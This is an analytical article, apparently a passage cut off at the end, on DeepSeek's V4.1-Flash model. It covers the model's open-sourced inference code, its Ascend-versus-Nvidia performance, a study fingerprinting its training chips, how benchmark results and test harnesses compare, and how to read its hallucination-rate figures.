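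Riley also reports that one DeepSeek cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day and brings in $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Most of those tokens are probably cached input. If the 97.2% cache hit rate that DeepSeek later reported for its Ascend service applied here, only about 4 trillion would be new. The $38 is revenue before any costs, and part of it may not be money DeepSeek actually received, if the company counts free chatbot use at API prices.

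### What someone needs to run it

DeepInfer requires Blackwell or Ascend 950 chips. The model's weights take up about 315 GB, not counting the Engram tables, which can be kept in a server's main memory. That is too much for one Blackwell B200 but fits on two, consistent with DeepSeek's minimum of two chips for reading input.

Running the model economically takes many more chips than fitting it in memory. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 64 chips for reading and 64 for writing. At $3 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for a smaller server, this would cost $384 an hour, and Blackwell chips may well cost more. To match DeepSeek's off-peak price, the owner would need to run about 8,900 tasks an hour like the coding example that cost $0.043. A company with one eight-chip server can run the model, but it can't spread the experts widely enough to get the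 same efficiency.

It would also have to write or find its own software for the missing parts. Science and Technology Daily reported in December that the shared cache, the coordination of the reading and writing machines, and the load balancing between copies of the model were still not fully public. DeepSeek acknowledges that the published code also lacks a hand-tuned routine that DeepSeek uses internally. According to 钛媒体, this reduces overall speed by up to 5%.

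### V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips

Software written for one manufacturer's AI chips doesn't easily run on another's. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that most inference frameworks were built around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that Ascend users had to spend a long time adapting them. DeepInfer already supported Ascend in October, but DeepSeek's published benchmarks all came from Nvidia chips, and two features that make outputs identical from run to run worked only on those chips. The December release contains the code from DeepSeek's live Ascend service. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) lists deterministic sampling among the December release's additions, so Ascend may have closed at least part of the gap.

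In its announcement, DeepSeek identifies the hardware as the Ascend 950DT-PC16 UBL128, a system that links 128 chips. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, the median time to the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek says this puts the system in the "first tier" worldwide for delay and economy. It also says that Ascend chips have handled large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash, but doesn't give their share of the total.

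The chips read only a small part of the 98,000 tokens in those 277 milliseconds, because 97.2% of the input came from the cache, according to 凤凰网科技. That left about 2,800 new tokens per request, which one chip can read in roughly a tenth of a second at the published reading speed. With an empty cache, one chip would need nearly four seconds to read the same input. A user who pastes in a long new document should therefore expect a longer wait than the median.

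凤凰网科技 also gives a reading speed of 929,600 tokens per second per chip, including cache hits. This figure comes from the same measurement: it is the 26,030 new tokens per second divided by 2.8%, the share of input that was new.

DeepSeek published a table with a comparison to an unnamed competitor. The figures below come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026).

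| | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend relative to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per second per chip, full load | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Output tokens per second per chip, full load | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Revenue per chip per hour, off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

赵 thinks the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, and there is good circumstantial evidence for this. DeepInfer supports no other family of Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's separate figures for its attention routines show a similar gap, with the Ascend 950 at about a third of the B200's speed.

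DeepSeek's announcement gives the revenue from each chip but not the cost of buying, powering and maintaining it, so its claim about economy remains unproven. Ascend brings in 37% as much revenue per chip, so it is the better investment only if those costs are less than 37% as much. The measurements also cover only two hours on 1 December, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026).

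The published revenue figure of 117.9 yuan, or roughly $17.60, is plausible. At DeepSeek's off-peak dollar prices and the 80% load that 赵 reports, an Ascend chip that reads input would earn about $19 an hour and one that writes output about $13, so a mixture of the two could earn the published amount. About two-fifths of the reading chip's revenue would come from cached tokens, which it doesn't have to compute, so the result depends heavily on users who send the same text repeatedly.

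How far Ascend lags also depends on the number of users. 钛媒体 compared the two chips' writing speeds in DeepSeek's charts, which show tests with identical settings:

| Requests at once per chip | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

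On paper, the B200 can do 5.6 times as many 8-bit operations per second and has about twice the memory speed. Neither advantage matters much in a batch of 8 requests, probably because both chips spend most of their time waiting for data from other chips. As the batch grows, the B200 can use more of its capacity.

The 93% figure has little practical use because a busy service needs larger batches. 钛媒体 estimates that DeepSeek runs about 64 requests per chip, since the chart's speed per request at that level, 130 tokens per second, is closest to the 138 that DeepSeek measured. The published table suggests a slightly lower number, since 7,409 tokens per second divided by 138 gives 54 requests at full load, or 43 at 80%. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that Ascend would generate tokens about 47% as fast as a B200 with 64 requests and about 58% as fast with 43.

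Better software may not close much of the remaining gap. 赵 reports that after an update in late November, DeepSeek's attention routine used 98.5% of an Ascend chip's computing power when reading input and 86.1% when writing output. Liang Wenfeng told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind Nvidia's, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Supply is another limit. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei's AI computing capacity in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

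### The chips that trained DeepSeek's models

A model can run on different chips from those it was trained on, because its weights are only numbers. The Ascend service is therefore not evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to Chinese chips could free more advanced chips for developing the next models.

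The most detailed evidence on training comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published on 12 November 2026. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the nonprofit. US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China, but hadn't published technical evidence.

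The method relies on the random-looking numbers that software puts into a model at the start of training. A formula computes these numbers from a starting value called the seed. A chip computes many of them in parallel, and their arrangement depends on how many threads the chip runs at once, which depends on how many processor cores it has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on each of these two groups of chips, and another on Hopper.

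Training then changes the numbers, but traces of the original values survive. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that best matched the published weights. In a search that large, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result exceeds random variation. For each of the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

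Unemployment Labs also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer for all of them. Two of the six Blackwell matches are DeepSeek models:

| Model | Released | Chips on which the model was started |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (DeepSeek disclosed the H800) |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

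The evidence is stronger for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative it had identified, specially configured AMD hardware. It considers AMD hardware very unlikely for V4-Pro but hasn't ruled it out. AMD hardware of this kind is also restricted from export to China, so even if DeepSeek used it, the question of how it got access would remain.

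Matches this strong make coincidence implausible, but they show only where the starting values came from. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) notes that the whole finding depends on an inferred thread count. In principle, DeepSeek could have created the starting values on a few Blackwell chips and done the months of training on other chips. It's hard to see why it would, though, and the simplest explanation is that it used the same cluster for both.

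If so, Unemployment Labs estimates from the models' sizes and training data that V4-Flash would have needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500 for two to three months. These estimates are very uncertain, with wider ranges of 250 to 4,500 chips for V4-Flash and 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

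The weights don't record where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek could have rented them outside China, for example, and Unemployment Labs doesn't claim to have shown that anyone broke export rules. According to a senior Democrat in the US House of Representatives, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026) notes that Huang had earlier insisted there was "no evidence" of smuggling. His testimony was about smuggling in general, not DePue's findings, and he appears to have given few details.

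V4.1-Flash isn't among the six models. It has a new architecture and was pretrained separately, so the V4-Flash result doesn't apply to it. If DeepSeek had a Blackwell cluster for the April models, it may well have used the cluster again for V4.1-Flash, but that inference is based on the company's circumstances, not on the weights. DeepInfer's October benchmarks are separate evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell. They ran on Nvidia chips, and Blackwell is the only Nvidia generation DeepInfer supports, so DeepSeek could evidently use some of these chips, at least to run the model.

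DeepSeek may train its next model on different hardware. 赵 cites several unnamed sources who say it will use the next generation of Huawei's Ascend chips. Training would be a much harder test for Huawei than inference.

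## Benchmark results against the leading US models

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash-1017 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on several kinds of agent work but lower on expert questions and difficult command-line tasks. Riley found that Opus 5 still leads on seven of DeepSeek's eleven October benchmarks. Independent testers rank the update at or near the top of the open-weight models but behind a group of closed ones.

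### What the main benchmarks test

Most of these benchmarks test agents. The model works alone until it stops, and an automatic check then determines whether it succeeded. A score of 77 usually means the model succeeded on 77% of single attempts, a measure called pass@1.

DeepSWE v1.1 measures the share of problems in software projects that a model resolves. In benchmarks of this kind, a problem usually counts as resolved if the changed code passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

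*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Terminal-Bench as a set of agent tasks in a command-line environment. A typical task might be to repair a broken software installation or recover data from a damaged file. Programs then check the state of the computer after the model has finished. DeepSeek used three versions of this benchmark in September, with very different results.

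AutomationBench covers routine office work in business software. For example, an agent might have to find an order in an email, update the customer's record and notify the warehouse. Agents' Last Exam consists of longer tasks from professional work in many fields. Some include images, which the text-only V4-Flash ignored when DeepSeek tested it in the summer.

In CyberGym, the model receives the code of a real program and a description of a known security hole. It has to write an input that triggers the hole. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

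Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Each question has a short answer that a grader can check, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Models take the standard version without tools, but a second version allows them.

### DeepSeek's published scores

DeepSeek published its detailed comparison with American models in the September model card, the description that accompanies the downloadable weights. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the model, reproduces the card. The October scores come from DeepSeek's change log.

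| Benchmark | V4.1-Flash, September | October update | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| AutomationBench | 54.8 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 31.8 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| CyberGym | 88.1 | – | – | 84.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.8 | 42.6 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.9 | – | 63.6 | – |

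Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the only American models in the September comparison, so the higher of the last two figures in each row is the best US score that DeepSeek published. It is no longer the best US score on every benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reported that it scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, about ten points above V4.1-Flash's September score.

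The update scored higher than the September version on all ten tests that DeepSeek repeated. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* says the improvements are significant enough to bring the model closer to the frontier, and DeepSeek's figures support that. The September version beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the ten tests. The update beat it on eight, losing only on Humanity's Last Exam and ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning.

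Opus 5 is harder to beat. It wins seven tests: Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 4.0, two programming tests (ProgramBench and NL2Repo-Bench) and all three visual tests, going by its September scores. It leads by 1.0 to 1.6 points on the visual tests, 7.9 on ProgramBench and 13.7 on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek wins DeepSWE, AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and, by elimination, the newly added Apex Bench.

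DeepSeek also dropped nine of September's nineteen tests from the October list, including all three security tests. As a result, there is no official figure for how the update changed the model's ability to find and exploit security holes.

DeepSeek gives two September scores for NL2Repo-Bench, 65.4 in the change log and 64.0 in the model card. The October score is 68.2, so the update gained either 2.8 or 4.2 points. Since DeepSeek's own figures for a single model differ by 1.4 points, differences of a point or two between models shouldn't carry much weight.

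### Where the lead disappears

The three versions of Terminal-Bench give very different impressions of the same models.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| V4-Pro | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| V4.1-Flash, September | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
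| V4.1-Flash-1017 | – | – | 42.3 |

Version 2.1 has become too easy to tell these models apart. V4.1-Flash comes first, but all six models with a score are within 2.7 points of one another. Each solves nearly nine tasks in ten, so the order depends on the few remaining tasks, some of which may be faulty or odd. On version 4.0, by contrast, Opus 5 scores more than four times as much as V4-Pro.

Developers have also had more time to train on tasks that resemble the older ones. That could explain why V4-Pro and Kimi K3 keep up with Opus 5 on version 2.1 but fall far behind on the newer one. A model that can do short tasks but loses track of what it is doing in long ones would produce the same pattern, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

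DataNorth concluded in September that V4.1-Flash was excellent at "the agent tasks of six months ago" and in the middle of the rankings on newer ones. That was reasonable given the September scores, when the model trailed both American models and GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The judgement now looks dated, at least on this test, because the October update passed GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol and cut the gap with Opus 5 from 20.6 points to 9.5.

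Humanity's Last Exam shows a different kind of weakness. In September, tools raised V4.1-Flash's score by 27 points and Opus 5's by only 7, which brought the two level. The likely reason is that V4.1-Flash knows less and gains more from looking things up. Its base model had already scored well below the much larger V4-Pro on short factual questions. (Some answers to the exam's questions may also be online by now, which would help any model that can search.)

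DataNorth advises against using the model for a research assistant, citing its score without tools. That advice is too broad for an assistant with a search engine, since the model was as good as Opus 5 when it could use tools. The advice makes more sense for software that has to answer from the model's memory.

On the same exam's text questions, DeepSeek's claim that its small new model outperforms V4-Pro was true only after the October update. V4-Pro scored 42.7, while V4.1-Flash scored 39.1 in September and 44.0 in October.

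In security, the September model did best on CyberGym, the test with the most limited goal, where it only had to trigger a known vulnerability. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol there by 88.1 to 84.5. It lost to Sol by 62.8 to 74.3 on SEC-Bench Pro and by 15.3 to 33.7 on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. DeepSeek gives no CyberGym score for Opus 5, so the claim that V4.1-Flash leads on that test is based on a comparison with only one American model.

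### How DeepSeek ran the tests

For most programming tests in September, DeepSeek ran the model in the "minimal mode" of its own harness. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that this mode gives the model only a command-line shell and a file editor. DeepSeek made exceptions where a benchmark has official requirements. It used mini-SWE for DeepSWE and Claude Code for SEC-Bench Pro, and ran AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam in the harnesses supplied with them.

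DeepSeek did something useful here and published the September model's results in eight different setups:

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
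| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The same model's DeepSWE scores differ by 8.7 points across eight setups. That difference is three times the gain from the October update and far larger than the 0.2 points by which the September model beat Opus 5. The eight scores average 69.0, about five points below the headline figure.

The headline figure is still fair, because mini-SWE is the benchmark's official harness, and the model did better in it than in DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek also ran every DeepSWE task eight times in each setup, which reduces the effect of luck, and published instructions for repeating the test. But a programmer who uses the model in OpenCode should expect a score closer to 65 than to 74. Opus 5 may lose as much outside its best harness, or less, but DeepSeek didn't publish its rivals' scores by harness.

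October's largest gain, from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, is also hard to interpret because DeepSeek changed the harness along with the weights. It ran the test in its minimal mode in September and in Claude Code in October. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the September model scored 2.6 points lower in Claude Code than in the minimal mode. If the same is true of version 4.0, the new weights improved the model by more than the published 11.1 points. But the harness may affect scores differently on a harder test, and separating the two effects would require running one version of the model in both harnesses.

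DeepSeek lists the DeepSWE harness as mini-SWE in September and mini-SWE-v2 in October. If these are different versions, part of the 2.8-point gain could also come from the change in harness.

#### Effort and number of attempts

All the published September scores for the finished model use its maximum reasoning effort of 100, and DeepSeek labels the comparison with its rivals as one at maximum effort. But the default effort in vLLM is 50, according to its guide, so not everyone runs the model at the setting used for the scores. The "high" setting means 75 in DeepSeek's API and 50 in vLLM, so two people who both choose it can get different results.

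The model scored 66.0 on DeepSWE at effort 25, which is lower than the maximum-effort results of every rival in the September table.

ZeroBench is scored more generously than the other tests, because a question counts as solved if the model gets it right in any of five attempts. The October score of 51.0 is therefore higher than it would be in normal use, with a single attempt. If all the questions were equally hard, a model that answered only about 13% correctly on a single attempt would reach 51% in five. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had five attempts, so the ranking is still fair.

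#### Changes in the tests themselves

AutomationBench scores from different months aren't safe to compare. DeepSeek reported 31.8 for V4-Pro in August and 43.2 for the same model in September, while V4-Flash rose from 25.1 to 37.7. The summer figures are labeled "Public", so DeepSeek probably used a different set of tasks or a different version of the benchmark. The October figure has another label, v1.0.6, so some of the rise from 54.8 to 60.5 may come from a change in the test. The same is true of the ten-point lead over Opus 5, unless DeepSeek retested Opus 5 on the new version.

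DeepSeek's internal tests are less of a problem than they were in the summer. The July and August score lists included DSBench-FullStack or DSBench-Hard, two sets of programming tasks that only DeepSeek has, so outsiders could not check those results. DeepSeek left both out of the September and October lists. It has also released its harness, which was unavailable when it published V4-Flash's scores in July.

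#### The choice of rivals

DeepSeek compared the September model with two American models, two Chinese ones (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and its own V4 models. It did not include models from Google, Meta or xAI, although they were available. Franzen listed prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.6 on the day V4.1-Flash came out. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been an interesting comparison because it is also fast and relatively cheap.

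In the model card, DeepSeek describes the test conditions for V4.1-Flash but doesn't explain where its rivals' scores come from. If it copied them from other companies' announcements, the test harness and settings may differ from DeepSeek's own. If it ran the tests itself, it had less reason to find the best settings for a competitor's model than for its own model. Neither would be unusual for an AI company, but either is a reason to treat a lead of two or three points as a tie.

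The update's 3.0-point lead on DeepSWE falls into that category. Its 6.8-point lead on Agents' Last Exam is better evidence, particularly because both DeepSeek versions ran in the official harness.

### Independent results

When V4.1-Flash came out, The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* noted that nobody had independently verified its benchmarks. The first independent result came the same day.

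| Tester and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 10 September | Index that combines several tests | September version: 40 |
| Vals AI, September | Index of its own, "high" effort | September version: 57.86%, 15th of 56 models |
| Artificial Analysis, after the October release | Index of ten tests, maximum effort | October update: 45, second of 121 comparable models |
| Arena, 20 October | 7,498 sessions with real users | October update: first among open models, 11th overall |

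Artificial Analysis's September score put V4.1-Flash ahead of V4-Pro, as DeepSeek had claimed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reproduces the post announcing the result. Artificial Analysis later listed a score of 39 for the same version, probably because it had revised the index.

Three of the ten tests in the index overlap with DeepSeek's list: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and a variant of AutomationBench. The others cover areas that DeepSeek didn't report on, such as scientific programming and long documents. In GDPval-AA, for example, Artificial Analysis compares models head to head on work from finance, law, healthcare and other professions. The gain from 39 to 45 therefore shows that the October update improved the model on more than the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. The index also includes a test that penalizes false answers.

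Artificial Analysis ranks the update second of 121 large open-weight models. This ranking doesn't directly compare it with the leading American models, most of which are closed. The September version scored similarly to xAI's Grok 4.5, which already had a successor by then.

Vals AI ran the September version at "high" effort, so its result isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's maximum-effort scores. The difference is probably modest, because an effort of 75 already gives most of the benefit. The index score has a margin of error of 1.16 percentage points, and fourteen models scored higher.

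The model's rankings on individual Vals AI tests are more informative than its average. It came first of 34 models on one test, seventh of 94 on another and seventh of nine on a third. It finished in the top quarter on six of fifteen tests. Vals AI's tests cover more than programming, so these uneven results are consistent with DeepSeek's own figures, in which the model leads on some agent tasks and trails badly on others.

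Arena instead judges models on tasks that users bring themselves. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), the measures include whether users confirm that a task succeeded, whether they praise or complain, how reliably the model runs commands and how well it follows corrections. The October update came first among open models on all four measures and in Arena's web development ranking.

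Such a ranking has the advantage that developers can't train on the questions in advance. However, users may misjudge the results, as when someone who can't read code approves a program with a hidden fault. DoNews labels its item as automatically generated by an AI model, so its finer details deserve some caution.

The update ranked 11th overall on Arena, behind ten closed models, and was the highest-ranked open model. DeepSeek's own comparison, which included wins over Opus 5, covered only two American models. The Arena ranking doesn't mean that DeepSeek's scores are wrong. Many of the ten higher-ranked models may be ones that DeepSeek left out, and users ask for things that DeepSWE doesn't test.

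Impressions of V4.1-Flash can depend heavily on whose figures one uses, as Franzen's article on the September release shows. According to its headline, the model's benchmarks were "eclipsing" GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but according to its summary, early third-party evidence supported a case based on price and performance together "rather than a clean intelligence lead". Later rankings support the summary more than the headline.

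In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 models with American ones. The best American models were ahead on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek has since changed its architecture twice and now claims a lead in some areas, including software engineering, so the CAISI evaluation is useful mainly as a record of where the company stood a year earlier.

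### The gap in months

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, has estimated that Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Such estimates usually measure how long ago an American model first had a Chinese model's current ability. The result depends heavily on what counts as the same ability and when an American model counts as available.

DeepSeek's R1, for example, came close to OpenAI's o1, but the time between them depends on which o1 release is counted, even if everyone agrees on how good the models were. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1 came out, and the full version on 5 December, 46 days before R1.

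The lag behind Opus 5 depends even more on the choice of task for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's figures show no gap on DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. The update hasn't matched Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or Humanity's Last Exam, so the time by which it trails Opus 5 on those tests is still growing.

One could try to estimate the remaining time from DeepSeek's own rate of progress. The official V4-Pro scored 12.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in August, and the update scored 42.3 two months later. At that rate, DeepSeek would make up the last 9.5 points in about three weeks. On Humanity's Last Exam the same method gives absurdly different answers:

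| Starting point | Gain up to the October update | Time to make up 13.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, September | 5.8 points in 37 days | About 3 months |
| V4-Pro, August (text questions only) | 1.3 points in 65 days | Almost 2 years |

None of these is a sensible forecast. Scores don't rise in a straight line, and V4-Pro probably contains more factual knowledge because it is much larger. Someone could easily argue for a gap of either three weeks or two years by choosing which pair of results to compare.

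A broad index is harder to skew this way. In August, V4-Pro was roughly 10 points behind the best proprietary models on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. V4.1-Flash then overtook V4-Pro, and the October update added another five or six points. If nothing else had changed, DeepSeek would have closed more than half of the August gap in two months.

But newer American models have come out since Opus 5, three of them after DeepSeek's October update. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. DeepSeek couldn't have included these three in its October table, so anyone who uses that table in December to judge the gap is comparing DeepSeek with an older generation of American models.

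How much Gemini 4 Carbon's release status matters also depends on who is comparing the models. Customers without access couldn't use it in late October, so it didn't affect their choice. For a government assessing what American companies can build, it was relevant from the first day, as was any stronger model that existed only inside a laboratory.

Delays before release affect both sides. If an American company finishes a model three months before it releases it and DeepSeek waits one month, a gap of six months between the public releases is really a gap of

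6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months

between the finished models. DeepSeek had an unreleased model of its own in V4.1-Pro, which it was reportedly testing during the autumn. Outsiders rarely know how long either side waits, so an estimate based on public models may be off by several months in either direction.

Unreleased models are irrelevant to most companies choosing a model, and a single figure for the gap in months doesn't help them much. A programming team can give V4.1-Flash-1017 and an American model the same twenty tasks from its own projects, in the harness it already uses. Scores can differ by up to nine points between harnesses, so this small trial may be a better guide than DeepSeek's three-point lead on DeepSWE.

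## Hallucination when the model works as an agent

Six days after the October update, Ferreira (2026) described V4.1-Flash as fit for agent work but more prone to hallucination than proprietary competitors, in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* on the technology site Tom's Hardware. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The headline presents the problem as a tradeoff for the model's low running costs.

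The claim probably comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis reports that the September version of V4.1-Flash scored −5 at its highest reasoning setting, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 25. That gap is too large to be due to chance on a test with 6,000 questions. The two models were almost level on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

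The October update has different weights, so its AA-Omniscience score may be different too. Its better index result doesn't show whether that score changed, because AA-Omniscience was only one of the ten tests in the index.

A poor AA-Omniscience score is also at most indirect evidence about agent work, because the model answers short questions from memory, without tools.

### Knowledge and restraint

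The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that an automated system wrote from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The system filtered out questions that were too easy for current models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. If it replies that it isn't certain, the grader counts the question as not attempted.

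Suppose that a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong, and declines the other 15. Its accuracy is 40%. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions it got right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + declined) = 45 / (45 + 0 + 15) = 75%

Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula. Accuracy measures the model's knowledge, and the hallucination rate measures how often it makes up an answer when it lacks that knowledge.

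The model in the example has a hallucination rate of 75%, but only 45 of its 85 answers, or 53%, were false. The questions are also unusually hard, so the share of false answers should be much lower in ordinary use.

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In the example it is −5, the same as V4.1-Flash's score in September, but very different models can arrive at that number:

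| Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 55 | −5 | 31% |
| 40 | 45 | 15 | −5 | 75% |
| 47 | 52 | 1 | −5 | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was an example of this in 2025. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly but usually declined to answer the rest, so its hallucination rate was 26% and its net score was about −6.

V4.1-Flash is probably not that kind of model. V4-Flash answered 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and the V4-Pro preview about 43%, judging by its other scores. On short factual questions, the V4.1-Flash base model scored between the V4-Flash and V4-Pro base models. If V4.1-Flash's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was also between 37% and 43%, its net score of −5 implies a hallucination rate of roughly 67% to 85%.

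V4.1-Flash almost certainly hallucinated more than Grok 4.5 in the sense that it gave more wrong answers. Grok's net score of 25 means that it gave at most 37 or 38 per 100 questions, while V4.1-Flash gave at least 42, assuming that it knew as much as V4-Flash. But Grok may have been just as ready to guess and simply have known more. If it got 60 questions right and 35 wrong, for example, its hallucination rate would be 88%.

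### DeepSeek's scores and those of its rivals

DeepSeek's models have improved on this test since the spring. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the July scores come from the company's report on the official V4-Flash (Artificial Analysis, 2026). All the scores are from the original set of questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash preview, April | 37% | 96% | −23 |
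| V4-Pro preview, April | about 43% (calculated) | 94% | −10 |
| V4-Flash, July | 37% | 84% | −16 |
| V4.1-Flash, September | 37–43% (estimated) | 67–85% (estimated) | −5 |

In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI model that grades the answers, which could account for a little of the last improvement. It found that most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point after this and other changes (Artificial Analysis (2026)).

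A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, beating all four DeepSeek models. In 2025, it would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. They acknowledge this limitation of the net score, though no model came close to declining everything.

Proprietary models differ too much to provide a single standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a hallucination rate of 85% in July, one point higher than V4-Flash's. On the current question set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so it must get about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it gets about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 69%, which may be no better than V4.1-Flash's.

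The comparison is only rough because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that most models could answer, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing new scores with old ones.

Models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can't lower the score. On AA-Omniscience, a guess that is right with probability *p* changes the expected score by *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that attempts that may fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. A model trained largely on tasks of that kind might learn to guess on questions of fact too. This is speculation, though it would fit DeepSeek's emphasis on agents.

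### How errors add up over many steps

A person who asks a chatbot one question can check the answer. An agent uses its own earlier results, often without anyone looking at them. If each step is right with probability *q* and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is *q*ⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes 50 steps without an error only about 8% of the time:

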